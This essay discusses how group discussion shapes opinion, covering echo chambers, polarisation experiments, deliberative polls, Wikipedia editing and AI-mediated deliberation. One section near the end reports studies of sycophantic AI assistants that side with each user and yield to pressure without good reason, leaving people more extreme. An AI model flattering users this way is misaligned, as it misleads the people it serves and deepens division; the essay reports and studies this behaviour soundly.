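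Exposure to other views can burst a bubble, because the people inside have no particular reason to dismiss what they hear. In an echo chamber, it can strengthen the group's beliefs, because leaders can predict that outsiders will deny them, and every denial then seems to prove the leaders right. In 2016 a member of an online forum took a rifle into a Washington pizza restaurant to look for the child slaves that its members believed were there. He found none and gave himself up, but others on the forum decided that he was a paid actor.

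People can react like this without reasoning incorrectly. Suppose three people are each 80 per cent sure of a claim, and an outsider denies it. How far each should change their mind depends on what they already believe about outsiders.

| What the listener believes about outsiders | Chance of a denial if the claim is true | Chance of a denial if it is false | Confidence after the denial |
|---|---|---|---|
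| They are usually honest | 20% | 90% | 47% |
| They deny it whatever the facts are | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| They attack it because it is true | 90% | 60% | 86% |

The third listener ends up more confident than before, and has followed the rules of probability as correctly as the first.

Nguyen therefore thinks that trust has to come before evidence. His example is a young white nationalist who eventually rejected the movement after a Jewish fellow student kept inviting him to dinner. This would be hard to repeat for millions of people.

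He may be too pessimistic about evidence. In an experiment that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024, about 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, and an AI system argued against it with evidence that addressed their reasons. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and had not recovered two months later. Many of these people were probably not in echo chambers, and few echo chambers had yet taught their members to distrust AI. Still, carefully answering someone's actual reasons may work better than just exposing them to the other side.

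### Why two camps can stay apart

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of discussion, in which people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's. Suppose two camps disagree about how strictly to regulate messages to the stars. On a scale from 0 to 100, one camp stands at 20 and the other at 80. In each round, every member gives weight *w* to their own camp's position and 1 − *w* to the other's. The camps then move to:

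20*w* + 80(1 − *w*) and 80*w* + 20(1 − *w*)

The gap between them was 60 and is now 60(2*w* − 1). Each further round multiplies it by 2*w* − 1, so after *n* rounds it is 60(2*w* − 1)ⁿ.

| Weight on own camp (*w*) | Gap after 1 round | Gap after 10 rounds | Gap after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 24 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 48 | 6 | Almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 59 | 49 | 8 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

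Even a little attention to the other side eventually brings the camps together, but if that attention has a weight of only 0.01, this can take longer than any assembly will meet.

A weight that small could come from either a bubble or an echo chamber. Suppose the weight people give the other camp equals the share of what they hear that comes from it, multiplied by how far they trust it. People in a bubble might hear 2 per cent from the other camp and have trust of 0.5, while people in an echo chamber might hear half from it and have trust of 0.02. Both weights are 0.01. If organisers then arrange a meeting where 60 per cent of what everyone hears comes from the other camp, the weight in the bubble rises to 0.3 and the gap closes in ten rounds. The weight in the echo chamber rises only to 0.012, and the gap is still 47 after ten rounds.

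### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

In this model, nobody can end up more extreme than the most extreme person was at the start, because an average always lies within the range of the numbers that go into it. Real groups can go further, and like-minded people tend to hold more extreme views after talking to each other, an effect psychologists call group polarisation.

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie tested how discussion changes opinions, using about 60 people in Colorado in ten small groups. Half the groups came from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and half from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Each group discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples and tried to reach a decision, and members gave their opinions privately before and after. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all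 three issues and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, so the two sets of groups ended up further apart. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

In a later account of the experiment, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) report that people's anonymous opinions also became more extreme and more alike. This suggests that the members weren't only saying what their group wanted to hear. The study was small and covered only two cities, but psychologists have found the same pattern in many other experiments since the 1960s.

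One explanation is that members of a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for one side. Suppose six people each know three arguments for a climate treaty and one against, and no two people know the same argument. After they share everything, each knows 18 for and six against, so the difference has grown from two to 12. Anyone whose support depends on that difference will now support the treaty more strongly, although nobody has said anything false.

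Another explanation is that people compare themselves with the group. If everyone wants to seem slightly more committed than average, they all shift their positions when they learn the average. This raises the average, and they may shift again.

Discussion may shift a group's decision even when its members aren't like-minded, if one side's arguments are easier to make. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 people. Juries deciding on a sum of money systematically awarded more than their median member had favoured beforehand. Their explanation was that arguments for a large award have a rhetorical advantage over arguments for a small one. Something similar may happen in a global assembly on the climate, where arguing for more action is probably easier than arguing for less.

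### A weekend in Dallas

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to prevent these effects. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, bring them together for a few days and then ask the same questions again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one such poll, America in One Room, which brought 526 American voters to Dallas in September 2019. Another 844 voters answered the questions without attending.

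The organisers randomly assigned participants to moderated groups of about 13, so that most groups contained people from both parties. Briefing materials, checked by experts with opposing views, gave the best arguments for and against 47 proposals. The groups also questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. The groups did not have to reach a joint decision, and participants gave their final answers in confidential questionnaires.

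The parties began far apart on 26 of the proposals. On each, at least 15 per cent of Republicans gave the most extreme answer, at least 15 per cent of Democrats gave the opposite one, and most of the others who took a position leaned towards their party's extreme. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, report that the two parties' average positions moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26. An article in the online magazine Persuasion says all 26, but the journal article's figure is safer to rely on. Some changes were as large as 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the harshest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. Voters who stayed at home hardly changed their views.

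The participants answered the same questions again ten months later. These are their average positions on the 26 proposals, from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Subject | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
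| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |

The discussions moved opinion to the right on the economy and to the left on everything else, but most of this movement had disappeared by the following summer. When participants are compared with voters who did not take part, the lasting effect on attitudes seems to disappear entirely. A year later, however, participants differed significantly from the comparison group in how they intended to vote and how they voted, which Fishkin and colleagues attribute to greater political engagement.

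They argue that it does not matter much if attitudes revert, because a deliberative poll is meant to find out what the public thinks while the arguments are fresh. This is reasonable for advice on next month's legislation, but less reassuring when a decision will bind people for centuries, because even the people who made it might no longer agree with it a year later.

Discussion seems to have an effect beyond that of the briefing materials. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts of the process separately, in which people who only received information showed little or no change.

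### Like-minded crowds that became more accurate

Like-minded groups do not always become more extreme. In *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) put people into groups of only Republicans or only Democrats and asked them factual questions on which the parties tend to disagree, such as how much unemployment changed under President Obama. Participants, who numbered 2,240 according to the news site Inverse, answered, saw the average answer of others in their group and could then revise their own. Individual answers became 35 per cent more accurate, according to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019). Republicans' and Democrats' answers also moved closer together, although the two had no contact.

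A likely reason, which Joshua Becker and Damon Centola found in earlier work, is that people with accurate answers tend to revise them less. Suppose the true figure is 50 and three people guess 50, 70 and 90, which average 70. The first person stays at 50, the second is already at the average and stays at 70, and the third moves halfway to the average, to 80. The new average is about 67, which is closer to the truth, even though nobody told them the true figure.

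This was easier than the discussions in Colorado because the questions had right answers and the participants, who exchanged numbers, couldn't collect one-sided arguments. Becker also points out that they were motivated to be accurate, and that a group that wanted to stir up controversy might behave differently.

Reminding people of their politics can undo the benefit. In 2018 Douglas Guilbeault, Becker and Centola reported that mixed groups of Democrats and Republicans learned from one another how to read a graph of climate data, but that showing party logos on the screen stopped this. In *Epistemic spillovers* (2019), Marks, Copland and colleagues found that people preferred advice from those who shared their politics on a task unrelated to politics, even when others were more accurate. This preference is a mild form of the distrust that Nguyen describes.

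A group's decisions also depend on how much influence a few people have. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that whether influence makes a crowd wiser depends on both how centralised the network is and how people's first estimates are spread. If everybody listens to one person, the group does well when that person is more accurate than the rest and badly otherwise. Many members of the 2021 global assembly treated their facilitators as teachers, which put the facilitators in much the same position.

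### Political opponents on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors choose their own subjects but must agree on one text for each article. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied about 230,000 English-language articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated editors' politics from how much text each had added to pages on American liberalism or American conservatism, and rated the articles' quality with software. Articles whose editors had more varied politics tended to be rated higher, even after allowing for length, number of edits and the editors' experience.

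For political articles, a one-unit increase in the spread of a team's political views multiplied the odds of a higher quality rating by about 18.6. One unit is the difference between a team that all think alike and a team split evenly between two extremes. The spread among all editors of political articles was only 0.04, and an increase of that size would multiply the odds by about 1.12 (18.57 to the power of 0.04). Mixed teams may not be the cause of the higher quality, because good articles may attract editors from both sides. The estimates of editors' politics were also rough. Their correlation with the party leanings that 28 editors stated in a survey was 0.35.

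The discussion pages behind the articles suggest how mixed teams might help. The most mixed third of teams covered a range of topics about 6 per cent narrower than the least mixed third did, and their language was 23 per cent more varied. They argued at greater length but with fewer abusive comments, and referred more often to Wikipedia's rules, such as the requirement of a neutral point of view. When both sides accept a rule, they can use it to settle an argument without having to trust each other's motives.

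*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) offers similar evidence from Wikipedias in closely related Balkan languages. A nationalist group controlled the Croatian Wikipedia for years. The Serbian one avoided this, perhaps partly because its editors were politically divided.

### Letting an AI draft the agreement

People can also deliberate without talking to one another directly. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published a study of the "Habermas Machine", an AI system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas that drafts statements people with different opinions might all accept. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and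 another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule then uses the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that researchers tested the system on 5,734 people in Britain in spring 2023. Just over 56 per cent preferred its statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were less divided afterwards. The system initially weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but gave minorities somewhat more weight after processing the criticisms.

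The main objection to the system is that approval is a poor measure of good deliberation, since people may approve of a statement because it is too vague to disagree with. The system's model is now long out of date, and a newer one might write better statements, but that would not answer this objection. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think people should organise deliberation with consensus as its goal. Another critic, Palomo Hernández, argues that choosing the training data, target and voting rule already involves taking a view of what deliberation is for. The voting rule matters because, as Arrow and Riker pointed out, different fair rules can pick different winners.

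Later work has tried to involve more people. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so human attention limits how many can take part. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This would save time, but the people represented might never hear one another's reasons. The result would be closer to Yudkowsky's proposal to predict what people would want than to an assembly where people change their own minds.

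### Echo chambers online and agreeable assistants

It is hard to say how many people are in bubbles or echo chambers online. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) notes that researchers have defined both terms in so many ways that their findings are sometimes impossible to compare. David Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 studies in 2025 and found that the results tended to depend on the method. Studies of who connects with whom on social media mostly found echo chambers, while studies of everything people read and watch mostly did not. Nguyen objects that evidence about what people read counts only against bubbles, because someone in an echo chamber can read an opponent's newspaper every day and believe none of it.

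Two experiments on American social media users fit his distinction. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reported in 2023 that about half of what a typical Facebook user saw came from like-minded sources. They cut this by about a third for some 23,000 users during three months around the 2020 election, and found no measurable change in the users' political attitudes. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues instead changed how much hostility towards political opponents people saw on X. After ten days, people who saw less hostility felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The effect is small and may not last, but it suggests that what people hear about their opponents matters more than how often they hear from them.

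AI assistants could create a bubble for a single person. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) point out in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that an assistant can seem balanced overall while agreeing with every individual user. If half of its users support a policy and half oppose it, and it sides with whoever is asking, its answers will be evenly divided but nobody will hear a contrary view. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate answers that agree with them more highly.

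Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish revising a position for a reason from giving in to pressure. In a small test, two assistants, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, tended to move towards the user's opinion on disputed moral questions and seldom gave a good reason. Both models are now fairly old, and the test did not measure how this behaviour affects users.

In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues studied that effect in experiments with about 3,300 people. Short conversations about politics with a flattering chatbot left people more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. People preferred the flattering one and saw it as unbiased. This resembles what happened in Colorado, but with only one person and a chatbot. If billions of people consult flattering chatbots before a worldwide debate, they may come to it with firmer and more divided opinions.

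### What separates good discussions from bad ones

| Setting | Members | What they exchanged | Had to agree on something? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado groups | Like-minded | Free discussion | Asked to try | More extreme and more alike |
| America in One Room | Mixed | Moderated discussion after balanced briefings | No | Parties closer together |
| Partisan crowds | Like-minded | Guesses about facts | No | More accurate, and parties closer together |
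| Wikipedia | More or less mixed | Arguments and edits under written rules | Yes | Better articles from mixed teams |
| Habermas Machine | Varied opinions | Written opinions and criticisms, through an AI | No | Less divided |

No single feature explains these results. The people in Colorado polarised even though they gave their final opinions privately, and groups became more accurate about facts even when all their members belonged to one party. Having to agree does not always do harm either, since Wikipedia's editors must settle on a text. The settings also differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

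Experiments in Finland have compared some of these features directly. In 2012, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä arranged discussions of immigration in mixed and like-minded groups, all with a facilitator, ground rules and balanced information. The like-minded groups did not become more extreme, and people who began hostile to immigration became more tolerant. Kim Strandberg and colleagues later compared like-minded groups that had a facilitator and rules with others that talked freely, and only the latter became more extreme. Good procedures can apparently make up for a lack of variety among members, at least over a day or so and among Finns, who trust one another more than most people in the world do.

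An assembly for humanity could not take that trust for granted. Its members might sit in perfectly mixed groups and still give one another's views almost no weight. Facilitators would also have to help members build trust, which takes time. America in One Room kept people in the same small group all weekend so that they could get to know one another, and a longer assembly could do more of this.

### Agreement and better judgement

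Agreement alone is poor evidence of good judgement, because a group's members may have copied one another rather than understood the question better. In the averaging model, the two camps always meet at 50, whatever the right answer is. In Colorado, the members of each group came to agree more, but the groups in the two cities moved in opposite directions, so the two sides cannot both have been getting closer to a single right answer.

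Some researchers would avoid the problem by not letting people talk. Hastie (2016) describes their view that the best method is to poll a large, varied group of informed judges and average their independent answers. This protects the independence that the jury theorem needs, but the judges don't learn what the others know, and an average is not much help when people must first work out their options. A compromise is to record private judgements before and after the discussion, so that anyone can see how they changed.

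For questions of fact, researchers can then check whether the later answers are closer to the truth. When the answer is not yet known, they can run many separate groups. Suppose 100 people discuss a proposal in 20 groups of five, and 85 per cent end up supporting it. If they had decided independently, about nine of the groups would be unanimously in favour (0.85⁵, or 44 per cent), and fewer than one group in 10,000 would be unanimously against (0.15⁵). If 17 groups were unanimously in favour and three unanimously against, either the members influenced one another or the organisers put like-minded people together. Assigning people to groups at random makes the second explanation unlikely.

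People in one group may influence each other through a good argument that the other groups missed, rather than through pressure to conform. To find out, organisers could give the other groups that argument in writing, without saying who made it or how many people it persuaded. If it changed minds there too, the argument itself was probably what persuaded people. If it did not, social pressure becomes a more likely explanation. Organisers could also vary the witnesses at random, and give some people the evidence without any discussion. A test like this could show how much of the 2026 global assembly's shift on animal farming came from its choice of speakers.

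These tests are less useful for questions of value, which may have no right answer. But if people who started with different opinions and met in separate groups all came to agree, and still agreed a year later after hearing the best case against their conclusion, that would be some evidence of the convergence Yudkowsky's proposal depends on. If each group instead settled on whatever most of its members had believed at the start, reflection would mainly have preserved those initial majority views.

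A single worldwide discussion could not be tested in this way, because there would be no other group to compare it with. During a long reflection, it might be better for several communities to debate separately for a time and then exchange conclusions. But they might learn to distrust one another while apart, and then have no reason to listen when they met.
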